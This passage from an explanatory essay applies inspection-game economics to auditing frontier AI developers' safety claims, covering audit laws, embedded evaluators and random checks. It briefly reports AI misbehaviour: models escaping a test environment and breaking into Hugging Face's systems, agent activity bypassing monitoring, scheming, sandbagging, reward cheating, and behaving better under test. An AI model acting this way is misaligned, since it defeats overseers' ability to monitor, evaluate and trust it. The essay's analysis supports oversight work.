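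Keeping inspection dates secret also achieves little if the inspected party controls the instrument. A city that can switch off its pollution monitor on high-pollution days does not need to know the dates in advance. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs of such strategic shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

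Another weak point is the inspector's own incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed several parts of this system together. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and other staff repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements. The changes to auditors' pay, a fixed fee from a central fund and later a bonus for accuracy, did not involve chance. Under the new system, auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limits, and the plants polluted less.

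Because the trial tested these changes as a package, it cannot show how much the random parts contributed. The repeat measurements most resemble the random checks in the models, with the auditor as the sender. Random assignment instead stops plants from choosing lenient auditors, but a regulator could achieve much the same by assigning auditors from a fixed list that plants could not influence. The new pay rules alone might also have made auditors more honest, since their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

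Random visits in Chile were more expensive and harder to organise than predictable ones because inspectors had to be on call for longer periods. The consumer campaign reduced the availability of hake by about 13 percentage points without any inspections, and the government later chose to expand it.

### How to spread a limited number of checks

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak show in a model of vendors' behaviour that spreading unpredictable checks evenly can be a mistake when inspectors are scarce. Suppose a vendor sells hake in two markets and will stop selling it in a market only if the chance of a visit there is at least 20 per cent. If the agency can manage a 25 per cent chance in each market, spreading its visits evenly stops sales in both. If it can manage only 15 per cent in each, the vendor carries on in both, and the agency would do better to make all its visits to one market, where it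 could raise the chance to 30 per cent.

This result applies to vendors who have already learned the true odds. In the model, unpredictable visits usually work better during the first few weeks, while vendors are still learning. The trial lasted one month, so it does not show which approach would work better over several years.

Banerjee and colleagues use their fitted model to ask how police should distribute 20 checkpoints over a period of up to 120 days. They choose the length of the campaign and the share of checkpoints on the main road, divide the rest equally between the other two roads, and draw the dates at random.

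| Drivers' beliefs about the campaign | Police announce its start | Best length | Share on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | more than 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

The drivers in Rajasthan had little experience of such campaigns. According to the model, they expected one to last only about three days and thought checkpoints on the third road were unlikely. Police therefore had to show over a long period that they might appear anywhere. Drivers with correct beliefs already know this, so a short campaign concentrated on the busiest road is enough. It still needs a few checkpoints elsewhere, because drivers would otherwise learn that the other roads were safe. The best lottery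 in this case gives one road a 90 per cent share.

Drivers with correct beliefs also most resemble the senders in the theoretical models, who know the receiver's rule but not the result of the draw. Announcing the start of a campaign makes it more effective in both cases, because drivers learn that the lottery is under way but not where the next checkpoint will be. Banerjee and colleagues compare this to the practice of American police departments, which often announce campaigns in advance. However, some of those announcements also give the exact place and time, which the simulated drivers never learn.

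The percentages in the table depend heavily on one imprecise estimate, the disutility to a driver of meeting a checkpoint. The model puts it at about 72,000, with a standard error of about 63,000, on a scale where the average appeal of the three roads differs by only about 0.2. With a disutility this large, even a one in 10,000 chance of meeting a checkpoint outweighs any preference for a particular road. That probably explains why nearly every announced campaign in the simulation eliminates drunk driving when drivers' beliefs are correct. Real campaigns are also less thorough. Surveyors who visited the planned checkpoints in Rajasthan found that only 63 per cent had taken place.

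### Simulated audits

Simulations can compare many schedules with little effort, but the researcher has to decide how the checked party behaves. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate companies that each file 12 reports in a row, of which an auditor verifies one or four. One company always overstates its results by 5 percentage points, while another does so only when it expects no audit. The table shows how many reports pass, on average, before an audit exposes each company.

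| Audit schedule | Reports audited | Always overstates | Overstates when it expects no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on a known date | 1 | 5.0 | never caught |
| Every third report | 4 | 2.0 | never caught |
| Random, dates published | 4 | 1.3 | never caught |
| Random, dates secret | 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The company that always overstates behaves the same way whatever the schedule, so surprise cannot explain why the random schedule appears to catch it faster than the regular one. The difference arises because the regular schedule happens to begin with the third report. If it began with the second, it would catch the company after one report, faster than the random schedule's long-run average of 1.6.

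Randomising the dates of checks helps only if the dates are secret. When the company can see them, it is honest on just those dates, so a random schedule is as useless as a regular one. When the dates are secret, the company has to guess. If it guesses four dates and overstates on the other eight, it escapes only if all four guesses are right, a 1 in 495 chance. In the simulation, the auditor caught it every time.

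The benchmark cannot show whether secret audits would deter a real company. Burnat and Davidson do not give the company any profits or penalties, so it never weighs the gain from overstating against the risk of exposure. It also does not change its behaviour after an audit catches it. The company that always overstates does so in eight unaudited reports, whether the audit dates are secret or published. The size of the overstatement and the amount of data behind each report are also illustrative, not estimated from real companies. The results therefore follow from the assumed behaviour and are not evidence of how often companies misreport or how quickly they adapt.

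*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses another kind of simulation, in which the participants choose their own behaviour. Language models, AI systems that read and write text, play sender and receiver. The sender knows several facts and decides which to claim, exaggerate or leave out. The receiver can check some of the claims, but each check reduces the receiver's payoff and the number of checks is limited. The sender incurs a penalty if a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including those it has not checked.

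Five models played this game in settings based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers. Senders switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting facts, depending on what the receiver could verify. Receivers improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave them written advice drawn from the most successful games.

These receivers resemble an evaluator without commitment, because each decides what to check after reading the message. The tournament therefore measures how well models choose their checks, but not whether they would do better by committing in advance to a lottery. Even a clear result would apply only to these models in these games, since language models may not respond to penalties as companies do.

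A direct test could use the earlier example of a developer who claims that two teams used different methods. The receiver would have to choose which team to audit by tossing a fair coin in some games and by following a fixed rule in others, and the sender would know which applied. With ten methods, the coin should lead to little more than half as many mistakes as the best fixed rule if the sender always makes its best claim.

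## Who checks AI developers' claims, and how checks are chosen

An evaluator can choose at random which of two teams to audit only if the developer would let it audit either. Outsiders have rarely had that much access to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, without seeing how the developer uses and monitors them internally. The companies' safety policies also let them decide when to use outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible".

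This began to change in 2026, when Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. None of the new laws and proposals is based on a model of persuasion, so applying persuasion models to them is an inference. How well those models fit depends on who judges the developer's claims, what evidence they see, who chooses what to check, whether the developer can predict that choice, and what the developer loses by making a false claim.

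### Reviewing what the developer published

A review of a Google DeepMind paper shows how hard it is to judge a claim when the developer has chosen nearly all the evidence. In 2025, the company published a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that tests suggested Gemini did not have both.

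*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review. Six reviewers together spent about four months of working time on it, using the safety case paper and other public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included any single incident that cost more than $1 billion. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or which DeepMind teams would use it. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

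They still found a weakness in the first step of the argument. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. Both changes got past ordinary oversight without any stealth, so a scheming model may not need exceptional stealth to do similar damage. Only the CrowdStrike accident clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but one counterexample is enough to challenge the claim.

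The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could on the tests.

The reviewers found no full analysis of how the model could cause harm, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had never produced one or had left it out. With closer contact, they write, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents. Sher distinguishes the same two arrangements, one in which the sender chooses which evidence to submit and one in which it answers a request. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers disclose when they hold further evidence and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

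The reviewers had no power over the release, so DeepMind risked nothing worse than public criticism if it made a false claim. But DeepMind did not have to publish its safety case, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that reviews like theirs could discourage developers from sharing. Like the aircraft manufacturer in the earlier example, a developer may do better by staying silent.

### An annual audit in Illinois

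A law can take the choice away from the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied.

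The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, but it does not approve or reject models. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, so the officials who can act on the findings may see less than the auditor does.

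The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials at the developer's premises and can forbid copies, but it cannot show the auditor only favourable materials.

The developer can also influence the audit by writing the framework, including the thresholds for deciding when an AI model's capabilities could be catastrophic. It may therefore be able to write a lenient framework and comply with it fully. In the model where the developer designed its own test, the evaluator could respond by setting a higher bar. The Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, but its job is to judge compliance.

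The developer also chooses the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. The Illinois rules do not include the random assignment of auditors or the random repeat measurements used in the Gujarat trial.

The developer knows when the audit will happen, because it is annual and the developer arranges it. This matters little for lasting evidence such as the record of a release decision, which an auditor can read months later if nobody has altered it. It matters more for habits that leave no trace, such as whether staff take safety alerts seriously when no auditor is around.

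The Act does not specify how the auditor should choose among thousands of records, but it requires the report to describe the audit's methods. If the auditor reads the same ten kinds of file every year, the developer will soon learn which kinds need to look good. Drawing files at random from a complete list lets the auditor publish its method without revealing which files it will check next.

The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. If a false claim were worth $10 million and the fine were the only penalty, the deterrence formula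 would require a 91 per cent chance of exposure. In practice, a developer would also have to consider its reputation and customers. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect honest developers that turn out to be wrong.

### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has similar penalties, but neither it nor California's main law on frontier AI requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two.

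California has added a voluntary scheme. Its governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator McNerney's office, which announced the signing, says the law sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, under a state agency's direction, from 1 January 2027.

Under a voluntary scheme, a favourable assessment is hard evidence that a developer can choose to obtain and show. If nearly all safe developers take part, an evaluator should treat the absence of an assessment as a bad sign. The evaluator can conclude little from it if only a few do, because a safe developer may have decided not to spend the time and money.

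Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test those models, as Charnock and colleagues note. The European Commission also has the power to evaluate such models itself. It could ask for a test that the developer did not select, which could give it an advantage over a reader of the developer's own reports.

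### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues call such arrangements embedded assessments.

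Two trial runs had already taken place. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The evaluator found that changing one setting could let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring, and that some activity by secondary agents was not monitored.

Anthropic had not known about several of these flaws, whereas the models assume that the sender knows the facts and may misrepresent them. A check like this is useful even if the developer is completely honest, and choosing targets at random can then help by leading evaluators to look where nobody suspects a problem.

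The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behaviour. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even evaluators working on site therefore have to choose what to examine.

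Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing an assessment when evaluators are not there all the time.

| Timing | What leads to a visit | What the developer can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer agrees to one | The date, and it can decline |
| Periodic | A fixed schedule | The date |
| Event-based | An agreed trigger, such as a serious incident | Often the trigger, before the evaluators hear of it |
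| Unannounced | A random choice by the evaluators | Only the period in which a visit may happen |

With ad hoc visits, developers may invite evaluators only when they expect good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives developers time to tidy up documents and coach staff. Unannounced visits make preparation harder and are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene. However, the evaluators may need vetting, supervision and secure equipment, and the developer may have to interrupt large training runs. Charnock and colleagues add that unannounced visits may help little where the developer could not easily manipulate the evidence anyway.

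They recommend continuous assessment. Where that is not yet possible, they suggest regular visits, with extra ones after important events. This interim plan does not include unannounced visits. But continuous access would make surprise checks much easier to arrange. An evaluator who already has clearance and a company laptop can decide in the morning which monitor to test that afternoon. If the team worked through a published list, the developer could prepare for each item as it would for a scheduled visit.

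One of their suggestions does involve chance. Evaluators could test a random sample of a developer's training environments to see whether a model can earn rewards by cheating. The purpose is to learn about the whole set from a part of it. Sampling also helps protect trade secrets, because this kind of data is sensitive mainly in bulk.

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff might still hide things from evaluators by censoring themselves or moving sensitive conversations to other channels, much as the fish vendors in Chile moved their hake into coolers. Evaluators who stay for a long time may also become too close to the staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings.

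A voluntary pledge carries no fine, so the main penalty for a false claim would be a critical report. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer could remove material confidential for security, legal or commercial reasons, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues discuss a weaker arrangement, in which the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the visit. Readers would then at least know how many assessments had taken place. In the earlier models of selective disclosure, a developer could benefit from hiding failed tests because nobody knew how many it had run.

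### Proposals for choosing what to check

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance that would tell readers how far to trust an audit. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

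Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the top two are not yet feasible. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of just confirming that the company followed its own chosen method. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major events, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

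The levels describe how much auditors can see, and a lottery is one way to choose what they check within that. A random check puts pressure on a developer only if it could pick something the developer wants to hide. An auditor who draws at random from 50 files chosen by the company learns only about those 50. A less intensive audit that could reach any of 5,000 files might do more to discourage false claims.

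*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), gives a more detailed plan for choosing what to check. AI now writes most of the new code at leading developers, and the people who approve it may not understand it. Under the plan, auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it, who would not be allowed to use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until somebody could. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

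Auditors could pick work because it is important or new, because it shows signs of careless review, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want some audits to be random so that the company can track its failure rate over time. An audit that targets suspicious work is more likely to find a failure, but the results do not show how common failures are.

The table gives their estimates of how many random audits are needed for a given chance of finding at least one failure. The last column applies the same formula to 17 audits per quarter.

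| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance with 17 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 99% |

If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, the chance that 17 random audits all miss the problem is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1 per cent. This assumes that the audits are independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of the teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. If the auditors choose three teams at random and divide the 17 audits among them, they have only a 58 per cent chance of finding a failure.

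The 99 per cent also refers to finding at least one failure, which is much easier than catching a particular one. If a company produces 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter, each has a 1.7 per cent chance of a random audit. By the deterrence formula, a team tempted to skip the effort of understanding its work would be deterred only if it stood to lose about 58 times what it saved when caught. A small random sample is therefore a good way to detect widespread neglect but a weak deterrent for a single team, unless the penalties are severe. Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining individuals who fail, so the penalty would fall on the unit and its releases. They expect the audits to encourage people to understand their work, but regard this as a secondary benefit.

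Several details of the plan would help to keep the checks unpredictable and binding. The people responsible would not learn of an audit until the auditors had prepared for it, and would then have too little time to fill gaps in their understanding. Until the meeting took place, a team that missed the deadline would face the same restrictions as one that had failed, so teams could not escape by delaying. Auditors could drop an audit they had chosen themselves if the work looked sound, but would have to carry out any selected at random. They would therefore be committed, like the evaluator in the checking game, to checks they might otherwise prefer to skip.

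The plan combines a random check with a fixed response to a failure, as in the example with two attack teams.

Safety research may also need checking, since developers and regulators rely on it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers in the field. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is small and Navaie coded it alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers with such a check is 0 to 28 per cent, and Navaie concludes that even 28 per cent would mean independent checks are not common in alignment research.

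His proposed code of practice includes spot audits, a lottery to select research for independent verification, and hash manifests, which are lists of digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. The lottery and manifests could work well together. If researchers had to register the fingerprints of their data and code before the lottery, they could not correct the files unnoticed after learning that their work would be checked.

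## A model release decided on three safety claims

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. A developer wants to release a new AI model and makes three claims about it:

- The capability claim: the model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, are below an agreed threshold.
- The safeguards claim: the model's safeguards stop users from getting harmful answers.
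- The security claim: the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are safe from theft.

The evaluator should approve the release only if all three claims are true, but it has time to check just one. Time can be this short in practice. Charnock and colleagues report that the on-site investigation at OpenAI was due to last two days, and was extended to six only because OpenAI agreed to further visits.

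### When the developer cannot change the facts

Suppose all three claims are true for 70 developers in 100. The capability claim alone is false for 15, the safeguards claim alone for 10 and the security claim alone for 5. A check always reveals the truth, and the evaluator can refuse a release but cannot impose a fine. Every developer therefore says all three claims are true.

| Evaluator's rule | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases refused | Mistake probability |
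|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Always check capability | 15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Always check safeguards | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always check security | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Check one claim at random | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the evaluator checks the three claims with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, its mistake probability is

0.30 − 0.15π₁ − 0.10π₂ − 0.05π₃.

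The mistake probability is lowest when π₁ is 1, so the evaluator should always check capability. More elaborate rules cannot lower it further. By the L-principle, the probabilities of misjudging a safe developer, a developer with a false capability claim, and a developer with a false safeguards claim add up to at least 1. The same holds if a false security claim replaces the false safeguards claim. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.10 and the second by 0.05, then adding them, shows that the mistake probability is at least 0.15.

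Random checks helped in the example with two attack teams because there were many ways to deserve acceptance, so the evaluator could use the developer's statement to choose what to test. Here only one statement leads to approval, and every developer makes it. The evaluator therefore learns nothing from the statement and is in the same position as a lone decision-maker choosing between tests.

If some failures are worse than others, the evaluator should multiply each failure's probability by its harm. For example, if releasing a model with poorly protected weights is four times as bad as the other mistakes, the security claim scores 0.20 and the capability claim scores 0.15, so the evaluator should always check security.

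An evaluator that does not know which claim is most likely to be false has some reason to randomise. Suppose it knows only that 30 of every 100 developers make one false claim. If it always checks the capability claim, it may miss all 30. If it checks one claim at random, it misses 20 on average, whichever claims are false. The first section describes this kind of planning for the worst case.

### When the developer chooses where to cut corners

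Now suppose every developer could make all three claims true, but can save money by skipping the work behind one or more of them. If the evaluator always checks the capability claim, the developer does the work behind that claim and neglects safeguards and security, so the evaluator approves an unsafe release every time.

American nursing homes respond to inspections in a similar way. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, finds that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients' survival follows the same pattern. Homes can anticipate the visits because they are roughly regular, though unannounced. The homes use what they know about the next check to decide when to cut corners, as the developer uses it to decide where.

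A random check catches a single false claim one time in three. Let g be what the developer saves by a shortcut, and let F be how much worse off it is than an honest developer if the evaluator catches it. The shortcut doesn't pay if

(2/3)g ≤ (1/3)F,

so the penalty must be at least twice the gain. Skipping the work behind two claims doubles the saving but also doubles the chance of detection, so a penalty equal to g is enough to deter that. The single shortcut is the hardest to deter.

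Even without a fine, a developer that could have won approval honestly is penalised when the evaluator catches it, because it loses the release. If the release is worth V and there is no fine, F is V − g, so the release must be worth at least three times what the shortcut saves. In the earlier example, a developer with a false claim had nothing to lose by trying, because it had no honest way to get approval.

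| Evaluator's rule | Facts already fixed | Developer chooses, F above 2g | Developer chooses, F below 2g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check capability | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| Check one claim at random | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 |

The table gives the mistake probabilities. A real evaluator would probably face both kinds of developer. Let c be the share of developers who cut corners whenever they gain from it and otherwise build safe models, and suppose the rest have the fixed failure rates above. Always checking capability leads to a mistake with probability 0.15(1 − c) + c, while a random check with a penalty large enough to deter corner-cutting leads to one with probability 0.20(1 − c). The random check therefore leads to fewer mistakes if c is more than 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

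With a larger penalty, the evaluator can keep most of the benefit of checking the most likely failure. If F is 9g, a 10 per cent chance of a check deters a shortcut. The evaluator can then check capability 80 per cent of the time and each of the other claims 10 per cent of the time. Its probability of making a mistake about developers with fixed facts is 0.165, slightly above the minimum of 0.15.

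The evaluator should also be more likely to check claims where a shortcut would save more money. Suppose that shortcuts on capability, safeguards and security save $30 million, $20 million and $10 million respectively. If the evaluator is equally likely to check each claim, it needs a penalty of $60 million to deter the most profitable shortcut. If it checks the three claims 44, 35 and 21 per cent of the time, a penalty of about $38 million is enough.

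### What a clean test result supports

So far, a check has always revealed the truth. A test of safeguards is less conclusive, because the evaluator can try only some of the questions that users might ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what evaluators can conclude when a model gives no harmful answers in a test. If 520 independent prompts produce none, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174.

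That is useful if the safeguards claim counts as false only if harmful answers are fairly common, but much less useful if rare failures matter. The table uses Kaur's figures for a test of 520 prompts. The last column gives the penalty that would deter a shortcut on safeguards if the evaluator ran the test one time in three.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result | Chance that the test exposes the problem | Penalty needed |
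|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.0g |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 40.6% | 6.4g |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 58g |

When the facts are fixed, a weak test is a reason to check something else, but when the developer chooses where to cut corners, it is a reason to run the test more often. In the first case, the value of a check is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the chance of exposing it. A test that finds 40.6 per cent of bad safeguards therefore prevents only about 4 mistakes per 100 developers, while a perfect test would prevent 10. In the second case, if the checks of capability and security are perfect, the evaluator can lower the necessary penalty from 6.4g to about 3.5g by testing safeguards 55 per cent of the time and dividing the rest equally between the other two.

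The figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations of the same question. With groups of ten similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts are equivalent to only about 274 independent ones under Kaur's correction. The test may also differ from real use, and a model may behave better when it infers that it is being tested. In either case, a clean result is weaker evidence about the release than the table suggests.

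A skilled search for failures can be much more informative than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that finds harmful behaviour in 90 per cent of unacceptable models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One such campaign that finds nothing is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. The hundreds of questions within a campaign still count as one trial, because the tester chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. Finding harmful behaviour once does not prove that a claim is false, because the campaign also finds it in some acceptable models.

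If the developer supplies the data, it may be able to weaken the check by supplying less. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, an auditor with 1,000 records allows for an error of about 3 percentage points and catches an overstatement of 5 points. With 100 records, the auditor allows for almost 10 points, and the same overstatement passes every audit. Requiring a minimum sample size solves this problem, but it would also fail an honest developer with little data.

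### Whether approval itself should be random

Once the evaluator has checked the capability claim and found it true, 85 of every 100 developers remain, and 70 of them deserve approval. With the facts fixed, the straight-line argument from the first section applies, and the evaluator should approve all 85. Approving at random nine times in ten would, on average, prevent 1.5 unsafe releases but block 7 safe ones.

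Random approval does not help when developers choose where to cut corners either. Suppose the evaluator checks one claim at random and, if the developer passes, approves the release with probability q. An honest developer spends g on the extra work and gets qV − g on average, while one that takes a shortcut gets (2/3)qV. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if V is at least 3g/q. With q at 0.8, the release must be worth 3.75g instead of 3g, because random approval reduces the reward for careful work.

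One of the exceptions to the rule against random answers described in earlier sections concerns staged release, where the evaluator can also approve the model for a few trusted customers. Suppose that developers with weak safeguards can show a failed test, while those with sound safeguards have no evidence to show. The evaluator could give a restricted release to anyone who shows a failure, and choose at random between a full release and no release for everyone else. This resembles the example of the foundation that chose at random between a large grant and nothing because a small grant was wasted on a large project.

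For the gamble to help here, restricting a safe model must be much worse for the evaluator than for the developer. That might be true of a software-repair tool that protects the public only if everyone can use it. Suppose a restricted release is worth 90 per cent of a full one to the developer but only 10 per cent to the evaluator if the safeguards are sound. With the foundation's other payoffs and proportions, the evaluator gets 0.96 from the gamble and 0.64 from giving everyone a restricted release. If both sides value the restricted release at the same fraction of a full one, the evaluator gains nothing from the gamble. An evaluator that can test the safeguards itself may not need the gamble.

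Another exception is the lottery used when the evaluator does not know how good a test the developer could have run. The evaluator would occasionally refuse a model that is 90 per cent likely to meet the capability threshold, so that developers with a better test have a reason to use it. If the evaluator can find out which tests the developer has, it can require the best one instead.

Random approval can also discourage developers of unsafe models from applying if favourable evidence costs them more. Suppose a developer can repeat the 520-prompt test and hide the failures. If its model gives harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time, it needs about 1.7 attempts on average to get a clean result, while a perfectly safe model needs one. If each test costs $100,000 and a release is worth $100 million, the probability of approval would have to be between 0.1 and about 0.17 per cent for only the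 safe model's developer to apply. Asking for a record of every attempt seems far more practical.

### Keeping to the draw

The case for random checks depends on the evaluator being able to commit to them. Once random checks have deterred deliberate shortcuts, the remaining failures are unintentional, and the evaluator would rather check capability every time. If developers expect this, they will neglect the other claims again. The evaluator can more easily keep a commitment to refuse a developer after a failed check, because it then knows that the release is unsafe.

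If the evaluator can't commit to how often it checks, a larger penalty may mainly lead it to check less, as in the earlier inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to them more strongly than the equilibrium predicts. A large penalty may therefore be useful even when the evaluator's commitment is imperfect.

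The evaluator could also have an outside body make the draw. The evaluator would publish the odds and wait for the developer to submit its claims, and the outside body would then select the check and keep a record. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would give the evaluator a reason to follow the result. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators and developers to agree on access before an assessment begins. The agreement would have to cover all three claims, because the chance of a security check won't deter a developer that can refuse the check after the draw.

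A binding draw could prevent the evaluator from following a lead. If the draw selects capability and a member of staff warns that the weights are unprotected, it would be foolish to spend all the time on capability. The evaluator can avoid this by reserving some time for leads, or by postponing the decision after a serious warning. It should use the postponement to investigate the warning in addition to completing the random check, since an evaluator that could replace the check whenever it liked would not be committed to it.

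### Repeated releases and honest errors

A developer that releases several models will learn how the evaluator behaves. If the evaluator checks the three claims in rotation, the developer knows after two releases which one comes next. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a claim at random for each release, independently of earlier choices. A false claim that the developer never corrects then has a 19 in 27 chance of exposure over three releases, or about 70 per cent. But if the developer takes a new shortcut on each release, each shortcut still has only a one in three chance of exposure.

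*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a company with 20 controls, of which an auditor inspects eight each year. If an inspection finds a fault 80 per cent of the time, the chance of catching a particular fault is 32 per cent in one audit and about 69 per cent over three. The three-year figure requires a new selection every year, because an auditor that always checked the same eight controls would never inspect the other twelve.

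The book recommends better detection or better targeting over more auditors. But perfect detection would raise the one-year figure only to 40 per cent, while inspecting 16 controls would raise it to 64 per cent. The book's argument therefore depends on automated checks being much cheaper than additional staff.

Some claims can also become false between releases. A developer might protect its weights for the evaluator's visit and relax afterwards. Ball and Knoepfle find in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* that random inspections are best when good work mainly prevents a breakdown, as it does in security. The evaluator could therefore check security on unannounced dates as well as including it in the release lottery.

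When developers are unsure of their own systems, a penalty cannot deter mistakes they do not know about, and it may punish careful developers for bad luck. With the failure rates in the example, a random check would expose an innocent false claim in 10 out of 100 releases. A large fine for each would discourage honest developers from applying.

The evaluator can refuse an unsafe release without treating the developer as a liar. It could reserve fines for developers that skipped agreed tests, hid results or described them falsely. Fining only claims the developer knew to be false would work less well, because the developer could avoid the fine by not checking whether its claims were true. The claims can also be more precise. A developer may not be able to know that "our safeguards hold", but it can know that "we found no harmful answers in 520 independent prompts".

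### The cost of refusing a safe release

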